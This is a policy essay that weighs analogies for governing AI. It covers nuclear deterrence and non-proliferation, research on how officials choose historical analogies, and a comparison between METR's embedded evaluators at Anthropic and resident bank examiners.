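Some strategists would rely on rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. Under mutual assured destruction, each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither gains by attacking first. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this idea to AI as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Hatz describes their reasoning, states can attack each other's most important AI facilities, and this shared vulnerability could deter any of them from trying to dominate the others by building superintelligence alone.

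The two threats work differently despite their similar names. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could fail to notice. In the AI version, a state threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, so it has to decide when the research has become intolerable. A closer nuclear precedent is Israel's bombing of a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor. Such a threat can deter only if at least three conditions hold.

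**Rivals must be able to see progress.** Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't detect better algorithms, which McCandlish credited with much of the recent improvement in AI. Outsiders who tried to estimate how much computing Anthropic used also got it wrong. Spies might do better, but a government that relies on them may not be able to explain to its rival or allies why it attacked.

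**The facilities must be open to attack.** The Syrian site was a single building. Developers who expect sabotage can spread their chips over many sites or put them underground, and this gets easier as training needs fewer chips. Any copies of the model's weights stored elsewhere would also survive an attack on a data centre, so an attack late in a project might achieve little.

**Both sides must know what would trigger an attack.** AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old and crude one changes its position in the world. AI becomes more useful by degrees. A state that can't tell when AI has crossed the threshold for an attack may attack too early or wait too long. The commentary concedes that superintelligence might create a sharp divide if it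 gave its owner a lasting lead, though it calls the concept unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with this case, so the objection does not refute them. But a sharp divide in the consequences would not help states much in deciding when to attack if nobody could see it coming.

Daley's more fundamental objection is that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable and roughly equal to the other, and an AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis. Supporters of the proposal can answer that the threat of sabotage is supposed to create the vulnerability. That answer works only if the threat is real, which again depends on the three conditions.

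Panda and McKeon also warn that a government can't easily stop planning for the worst when it is uncertain about a rival's abilities and the stakes are high. During the Cold War, American planners never quite lost their fear of a Soviet first strike. A government that fears permanently losing an AI race may see reasons to attack in evidence that it would consider harmless in calmer times.

The idea of deterrence can lead to conflicting policies. The chapter by Baum and three co-authors on lessons from other global risks also took the idea from nuclear strategy. According to Hatz, it suggested that threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure could help rival AI powers coexist. The policy from Hendrycks and colleagues requires the same infrastructure to stay open to attack. This contrast supports Hatz's view that nuclear concepts help people describe a situation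 precisely, but both policies still need evidence about AI.

### Where peaceful use ends

Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and judge the differences more significant. Their list is more useful if we ask which strategy borrowed from nuclear control each difference would affect.

| Difference | Inspecting chips | International ownership | Threats of sabotage |
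|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies lead the work | Little effect, since IAEA inspectors already visit commercial plants | Governments would have to acquire the assets first | Little effect |
| AI has uses throughout the economy | A low threshold would burden many harmless users | The owner would control much of the economy | Harder to tell which projects are a threat |
| Models are easy to copy | Inspections cover training but not copies | The owner could not recall a leaked model | Copies may survive an attack |
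| AI has not yet caused mass deaths | Governments may tolerate less intrusion | They are less likely to give up control | Allies may not support an attack |

Every row of the table counts against international ownership. Chip inspection does best, but only as a control on training. Klyman and Piliero reach roughly the same conclusion, despite their doubts about the analogy. They accept that governments could restrict who builds the most advanced models. They also want the United States and China to share safety technology, as the Americans once shared the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

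Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, is similarly selective. She criticises describing AI development as a new Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme of that kind to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary called the race "Manhattan Project 2". But she finds the comparison useful for one purpose, which is to show how concentrated power over AI is. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, which makes many Americans uneasy. The head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that might harm millions of people. The harm would come later, through people who misuse the model, and she quotes an essay by Panda and Chris LaRoche, who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to such a public release. These differences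 don't affect her point about concentrated power.

The most damaging objection to any treaty seems to be that AI, unlike nuclear technology, has no clear boundary between peaceful and military use. Klyman and Piliero write that a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. But the same AI system that helps chemists find drugs might help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

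Röhrlich replies that people had to draw the nuclear boundary too. She writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have centred on disagreements about where it lies. Iran, for instance, has enriched uranium almost to weapons grade while denying that it wants a bomb. The IAEA's own categories are also partly conventions. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* includes an excerpt from the agency's glossary that defines highly enriched uranium as starting at 20% uranium-235, while Afina and Lewis give more than 90% as the level for weapons. Even Klyman and Piliero's example supports her. They mention nearly 50 countries with which the United States has nuclear energy arrangements, and describe partners that agree not to enrich uranium, which means the boundary for those partners was negotiated.

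Her reply refutes the claim that a technology needs a natural boundary before anyone can regulate it, but it does not make the boundary for AI easy to draw. Nuclear negotiators argued about where to set the limit on enrichment, which they could measure and which always brings uranium closer to a bomb as it increases. AI negotiators can measure operations too, but as Kaplan's disclosure showed, the same number of operations can produce a much more capable model a year later.

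Röhrlich also observes that states adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. For AI, that might mean starting with warnings. Klyman and Piliero suggest that states announce large training runs, under an adapted version of the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which has navies give notice of dangerous manoeuvres. This is close to the agreement Daley imagines. Governments could set a low threshold for announcements, because the developer of a harmless run would only have to do some paperwork and give up a little secrecy. They would have to be far more certain that the threshold was right if crossing it meant a ban or an attack.

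## How people choose comparisons, and procedures for choosing better

The 43 works that Hatz reviewed all drew on nuclear history. Someone who started from aviation or banking instead would probably have considered different remedies. Psychologists and historians have studied how people choose comparisons, and a few researchers have tested ways of choosing better.

### Cues that should not matter

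In *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave students an invented crisis in which a totalitarian country threatened a small democratic neighbour, and asked them what the United States should do. The basic facts were the same for everyone, but Gilovich varied the details. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars, officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, and the president came from New York, like Franklin Roosevelt. In the other, refugees fled in small boats, the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War, and the president came from Texas, like Lyndon Johnson.

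Students who read about a possible intervention recommended a more forceful response when the description echoed the Second World War than when it echoed Vietnam, even though the echoes came from details such as the name of a briefing room, which had no bearing on whether the intervention would succeed. Gilovich found a similar effect when people judged the prospects of young football players who had an irrelevant link to a famous professional.

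The students read only a short description and had nothing at stake, so the experiment can't show that a cabinet would be as easy to sway. Officials know more about the crisis they are facing, but they also remember more past crises that an irrelevant cue could bring to mind.

### Korea, Munich and Vietnam

The best evidence about real decisions comes from *Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong. He read declassified records and interviewed former officials to find out how comparisons affected President Johnson's decisions to begin sustained bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965 and to approve a large increase in ground troops that July.

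Khong concludes that the Korean War of 1950–53 was the analogy that influenced officials most, although they often mentioned Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler's demands on Czechoslovakia in 1938. He argues that an analogy helps policymakers answer six questions, and that officials could draw an answer to each from Korea.

| Question | Answer that Korea suggested |
|---|---|
| What is happening? | A communist north is attacking a non-communist south |
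| What is at stake? | If the attack succeeds, others will follow |
| What should we do? | Send American forces |
| Will it work? | Probably, because it saved South Korea |
| Is it right? | Yes, we would be resisting aggression |
| What could go wrong? | China may enter the war if we go too far |

The last answer is the most useful for testing Khong's theory. Munich gave officials a reason to resist but none to limit the fighting. China had sent a huge army into Korea in late 1950 as American-led forces approached its border. Officials who had Korea in mind would want to fight while avoiding anything that might provoke China again, which is roughly what Johnson did. He chose gradual bombing over the heavier campaign his military chiefs preferred, and sent troops without invading North Vietnam or calling up the reserves.

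Sceptics suspect that leaders choose a policy first and then pick an analogy to sell it. Khong replies that officials used the same analogies in private, and that the Korean one explains how Johnson intervened as well as why. This reply is good but incomplete, because a private memo to a president is also meant to persuade, and a cautious president might have feared China without thinking of Korea. Khong's case is stronger as a claim that the Korean analogy made some options look sensible and others reckless than as a claim that Johnson would have stayed out without it.

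At least one official spotted the problem in time. In October 1964 George Ball, the second-ranking person at the State Department, listed differences between Korea and South Vietnam in a long memo. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate and the support of many other countries. South Korea had a stable government and soldiers who were willing to fight, while South Vietnam's governments kept falling and its people were tired of war. The Korean War also began with an open invasion across a border, whereas North Vietnam was infiltrating the south gradually.

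Several of these differences were relevant. A stable local government and a willing local army are support factors for foreign help, and South Vietnam had neither. Ball's colleagues read his arguments and went ahead anyway, so the failure can't be explained by nobody having thought about disanalogies.

### How comparisons for AI reach policy

AI has attracted far more comparisons than Vietnam did. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 of them, including a brain, a slave, a weapon, electricity and a "stochastic parrot". He sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. The list is broader than the comparisons between risks discussed so far, and some entries, such as "black box", are closer to descriptions than to arguments.

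Maas traces five routes by which a comparison can affect policy.

- **Invention.** Describing electric cars as computers on wheels reportedly helped to keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. Soviet ideologists rejected the idea of a thinking machine, which pushed their scientists towards other uses of computers.
- **Research.** A comparison influences which disciplines study a technology. For example, lawyers have found it easier to study software by treating code as something like a legal text.
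- **The agenda.** Campaigners won bans on blinding lasers and landmines by stressing the injuries they cause. The same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".
- **Policy design.** Officials who treat AI as a product will reach for product safety law, which doesn't cover dangers that arise during development.
- **The courts.** Artists suing the makers of image generators called the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others compared a generator to an inspector who measures every picture and keeps none, which would favour the companies.

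The last route is probably the easiest to observe, because judges explain their reasons in writing and have to decide which existing category a new thing belongs to. The evidence for the others is mostly single cases. For instance, Maas writes that treating the internet as a domain of war, like land or sea, led to a larger military role and to the creation of US Cyber Command. The armed forces might well have created something similar under another name, since other countries were attacking their networks.

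He also cites a 2011 experiment in which some people read that crime in a city was a "beast" and others read that it was a "virus". The "beast" group favoured policing and punishment more, and the "virus" group put more weight on public health measures, but most people in both groups favoured policing. Other researchers failed to find the effect in 2014, and the original team found it again in 2015. A single metaphor probably moves opinion a little, which could matter when a decision is close.

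Maas says that an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. This is reasonable when someone calls data "the new oil" to convey that it is valuable, but too lenient when someone uses an analogy to infer that a remedy will work, because the remedy may fail.

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who studies the future of AI, made the harsher complaint that people who warn about AI choose analogies for the picture they evoke. Someone might compare training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which seems affectionate until it grows up and attacks its owner. Barnett asked why nobody picks a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a well-treated creature could turn out to be dangerous, but to show that this is likely, the speaker needs a reason to compare AI to a chimpanzee rather than a dog, and usually gives none. Barnett wanted people to rely on detailed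 arguments about AI instead of analogies.

One reply was that analogies are unavoidable here, because people understand every unfamiliar subject through familiar ones. The AI systems in dispute did not exist yet, so no one could study them directly. Barnett expected them to be much like existing AI systems, shaped by people to fit into society, and called this a straightforward extrapolation. A critic answered that Barnett was also reasoning from a familiar case to an unfamiliar one, without stating the comparison.

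The reply is right that banning analogies would mostly hide them, but it doesn't answer Barnett's charge that people choose them selectively. Barnett had also accepted a legitimate use of analogies, which is to look for every relevant case, including those that don't suit the argument, and see how often the outcome occurred. Another reader made the easier suggestion that a writer who offers one analogy should also offer a rival and explain where AI falls between them. Researchers have tested similar methods in other fields and found that they improved people's predictions.

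### Tests of structured comparison

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, tested one such method in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). They asked experts to predict what the parties would decide in eight real conflicts, which they had disguised so that nobody would recognise them. Some experts simply gave their judgement. Others followed a procedure:

1. List past conflicts that resemble this one.
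2. Rate how similar each of them is to it.
3. Say which of the possible decisions each past outcome corresponds to.

An administrator then took each expert's forecast from the case that expert had rated most similar. Because the experts did not make the final prediction, they had less opportunity to skew the comparison towards an answer they already favoured.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
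| Chance | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Experts who listed at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Unaided experts did barely better than guessing. The structured method was clearly better, though still wrong more often than right, and letting experts collaborate made no difference. The 60% figure for experts who could name several relevant conflicts and had worked on one of them needs some caution, because such experts may be better forecasters anyway. In earlier work on the same conflicts, Green had asked students to role-play the parties, and their decisions matched the real ones about 60% of the time. Role-playing may therefore improve forecasts more than analogies do.

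Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer studied the use of several comparisons at once in *Robust Analogizing and the Outside View* (2012). In one study, they asked private equity investors to predict the return on a deal they were considering, and then to think of comparable past deals. The investors typically expected the current deal to do much better than the past deals they named. In another study, on film revenues, forecasts that combined several past films, weighted by similarity, were more accurate than forecasts from the single best match.

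The weighting works like this:

$$\text{forecast} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here y is the outcome of past case i, and w is someone's rating of how similar that case is to the new one. Suppose we want to know whether scientists will keep to a voluntary ban on making mirror bacteria. The similarity scores below are invented and are out of ten. An outcome of 1 means the researchers in that case appear to have complied.

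| Earlier call for a pause | Similarity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 6 | 1 |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 7 | 1 |
| Heritable embryo editing, 2015 | 5 | 0 |
| Powerful AI models, 2023 | 2 | 0 |

The forecast is 13 ÷ 20, or 65%. Somebody who thought of only one case would have been certain of success if it was the 1974 pause, or of failure if it was the gene-edited babies. The weights are still open to argument, and raising the weight for embryo editing from 5 to 10 lowers the forecast to 52%.

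A larger problem is that the two successful pauses lasted about a year or less, while a ban on mirror bacteria would have to hold indefinitely. Changing the weights can't correct for this, because none of the cases in the table held for nearly that long. The calculation is mainly useful for showing how few cases there are and how much they differ from what the planner needs.

Both sets of researchers also tested predictions rather than borrowed policies. A conflict ends in one of a few possible decisions and a film sells a known number of tickets, so the researchers could score each forecast. Someone who borrows a safeguard against a catastrophe may never find out whether it worked. Nobody has shown that considering several cases helps people borrow safeguards, though it seems reasonable to expect that it would.

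### Untested procedures

The historian Ernest May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt taught a more demanding method to American officials and published it in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advise officials to start by separating what they know about the situation from what is unclear and what they are presuming. Officials should turn to analogies only after that, and write down how each one that comes to mind resembles the present case and how it differs.

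One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Officials remembered that the 1918 flu had killed tens of millions of people, and President Gerald Ford backed a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and the government suspended the programme after about 40 million Americans had been vaccinated, because some of them had developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

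A list made in the spring of 1976 would have included some alarming likenesses, since the virus had spread between soldiers and killed a healthy young man. It would also have included the fact that nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere else. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the government's advisory panel, asked what new information would change the panel's mind about vaccinating everyone, a question Neustadt and May recommend to all officials. One answer might have been that the government should make the vaccine but store it until a second outbreak appeared.

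The Vietnam case shows that a list of differences can mislead. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote a memo on whether France's defeat there in 1954 was a useful analogy for the United States. He listed differences, including that France had been a colonial power with a divided public at home, and concluded that America's position was much better. Neustadt and May discuss the memo as an example of how officials dismiss an unwelcome comparison. Ball's list looks much like Bundy's, but it is better because several of its differences affect whether American help could work. It matters much less that a country isn't a colonial power if the local government it supports can't hold the loyalty of its own people. Each entry in a list therefore needs an explanation of what it would change.

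Richard Rose, a political scientist, wrote *Lesson-Drawing in Public Policy* (1993) for governments that want to learn from programmes in other places. He asks them to look for programmes that deal with a similar problem, build a model of what makes one of them work where it already runs, design a version for the new setting, and estimate its effects there in advance. The new version may be a copy, an adaptation, a combination of several programmes, or something new inspired by another country's experience. Rose expects transfer to be easier when a programme has a simple chain of cause and effect, calls for a small change, and does not depend on institutions that only one country has.

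Hospitals skipped the modelling step when they adopted aviation's reporting forms without the analysts who read the reports. Rose's method is closer than Neustadt and May's to the idea of support factors, because it starts from the mechanism rather than the resemblance.

Vermeer instead starts from the features of the target. He looked at how governments came to manage nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. If a kind of AI poses grave dangers, needs large resources and depends on physical assets that inspectors can track, he suggests controls like those for nuclear technology. AI that poses little danger could have light rules like those for the internet. For AI that is dangerous and easy to obtain, he points to genetic engineering as the model.

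This is a convenient way to generate options, and it avoids arguing about whether AI as a whole "is like" nuclear weapons. But each category rests on the history of one technology, so we can't tell whether that technology's governance suited its features or arose by chance. AI can also change category. Kaplan's disclosure that many leading models needed less computing than outsiders thought weakens the case for treating them as a technology that needs large resources. A regulator who matched AI to a category by its features in 2023 would have to do it again.

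No trial has compared officials who use these three procedures with officials who don't, though a trial of at least part of the task would be feasible. Researchers could give policymakers descriptions of past transfers, such as the checklist in Ontario or smaller classes in California, with the names removed, and count how often each procedure led them to predict the result correctly.

### Resident bank examiners as a model

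We can practise on a strategy borrowed from banking in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff got company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The month before, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had promised such access and cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. American regulators keep teams of these resident examiners at the largest banks.

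Bank examiners find out what is going on inside a bank and get the bank to fix what is wrong. Working in the building helps with the first function, but the second depends on their agency's powers. The roles that Amodei and Anthropic describe for embedded evaluators are all versions of the first. Amodei wants evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

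Bank examiners have a mixed record. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades run from London while its main federal regulator had roughly 65 examiners assigned to the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld information from them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, a Federal Reserve review found that supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not done enough to get them fixed. These cases show that examiners with access to a bank may still not learn what is wrong, and may not get problems fixed when they do. They don't show that the system is useless, because nobody can count the failures that examiners prevented.

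Four support factors seem necessary for the arrangement to work.

| Support factor | Resident bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Law gives access and the power to punish | Access by agreement, no power to punish |
| Independent funding | Compulsory fees from banks | No payment, but free use of AI models |
| Confidentiality | Findings stay secret, with penalties for leaks | Strict internal rules, and redactions in public reports |
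| Protection from capture | Some formal rules, with a patchy record | Limits on financial ties, but close social ones |

By law, examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath, and the bank can't send the examiners away. Regulators can fine the bank, order it to change its practices and remove its executives.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The essay is polemical and exaggerates a little in saying that bank regulators will send bankers to prison, since only courts can do that. But its central point is correct, and the difference matters for the second job because METR cannot make Anthropic fix anything. It also matters for the first job, because evaluators who know that a company can withdraw their access have a reason to avoid provoking it, even if nobody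 threatens them.

Independent review could supply this factor. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In November, Amodei listed embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. As of mid-October, there was no law or agreed standard for such reviews, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

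**Independent funding.** The agency that supervises America's national banks gets almost all its money from fees those banks pay, not from taxpayers. The fees are compulsory and follow a published schedule, which protects the agency's independence. This protection failed when banks could choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a federal agency with a reputation for leniency, and its fees went to that agency instead. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished its new regulator.

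METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though AI companies have given it access and free tokens to use their models. Gyges replies that tokens are these companies' main product, so the gift is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces some of METR's grants back to Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic, but admits that part of this link is guesswork.

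METR seems well able to do without the tokens, since its *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The parallel with Countrywide is more worrying, because Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. They could replace even a well-funded evaluator with a more lenient one.

**Confidentiality.** A bank will be franker with examiners if it trusts them not to tell its competitors. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes METR's six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a code name. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run up charges on public models, and in May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully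 to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

On paper, then, this factor is mostly in place, but confidentiality plays a different role in the two settings. The public rarely learns what examiners found at a particular bank, which is tolerable because a public authority has the full findings and can act on them. METR has no such authority behind it and has influence mainly by publishing, so each fact that Anthropic removes weakens the check.

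Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but Anthropic can require redactions. The effect was already visible in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. It let METR disclose this and describe in general terms what was missing.

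Anthropic's reason is plausible. The conflict will recur because, as a source quoted by Reuters explains, the information a company considers most valuable can overlap with the information needed to judge how dangerous its models are. Readers of the assessment have to take METR's word for much of it. That may be reasonable, but METR's independence matters more when readers can't check the evidence.

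**Protection from capture.** Regulators who spend years inside a company may come to see things its way. A 2004 law bars senior American examiners from joining a bank they have supervised until a year after they leave their agency. Such rules don't fully prevent capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. Its staff told him that they and their colleagues deferred too readily to the banks.

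Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accounting firm with such ties might have to decline the audit.

METR's publications so far are somewhat reassuring about its independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed a warning threshold. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to say so in public. Still, METR risked fairly little by disagreeing, because it agreed with Anthropic about the danger itself, and it hasn't yet had to report something that would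 make Anthropic lose a major product.

Gyges also objects that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, but this difference matters less than it seems. JPMorgan had around 260,000 employees in 2012, or about 4,000 for each resident examiner from its main regulator. Even if Anthropic had 10,000 employees, it would have only about 1,700 for each METR evaluator.

A bank examiner has an advantage that none of the four factors covers. Banks must report their finances in a standard form, and the law sets the minimum capital they must hold, so an examiner can compare a bank's reported capital with the legal minimum. METR says that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need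 expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

### What to change

The access is worth keeping because it lets outsiders see things that a company would never publish, even if they have no power to punish the company. Anthropic and legislators would need to adapt the rest.

The most useful change would be to give the unredacted reports to a government institute that already handles secret information. The institute could read the evidence that Anthropic removes and state whether it supports METR's conclusions. Secrecy is acceptable in bank supervision because a public body sees the confidential evidence, and this change would restore that safeguard. It would also address some of Anthropic's concern about rivals, although the institute would need better security than METR does because it would hold secrets from several companies.

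Legislators could also stop companies from choosing their own evaluators. A public body could assign evaluators and pay them from a compulsory fee on all the leading developers, which would remove the need for free tokens. Evaluators would rotate between companies every few years and couldn't take a job at a company for a period after they stopped evaluating it. Reuters found that one of the protections under discussion reflects the companies' wish to stop evaluators from working at two of them at the same time. Rotation would conflict with that protection only if it were quick.

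Until there is a law, Anthropic could make its promise harder to break by agreeing to a fixed term and to public notice, with reasons, if it ends METR's access early. It could also use a more modest term than "bank examiner". "Resident auditor" would be closer, though auditors also have legal duties that METR doesn't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and people who hear "bank examiner" may think a government has already settled that question.

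Amodei has a more ambitious use for embedded evaluators, which he considers the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable. For that purpose, METR would have to convince Anthropic's competitors as well as the public. A rival deciding whether to delay its own model will want to know that Anthropic is delaying too, and it can't learn much from a report with the most informative evidence removed. The public body could also confirm to each company that the others were keeping their word.

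Alexander's question is worth putting to Anthropic and METR now, while they are on good terms. If METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to release, and Anthropic redacts the reasons or ends METR's access, people should stop citing the arrangement as supervision. The comparison with bank examiners will deserve some of the trust that Anthropic is asking for if METR publishes that conclusion and keeps its access.
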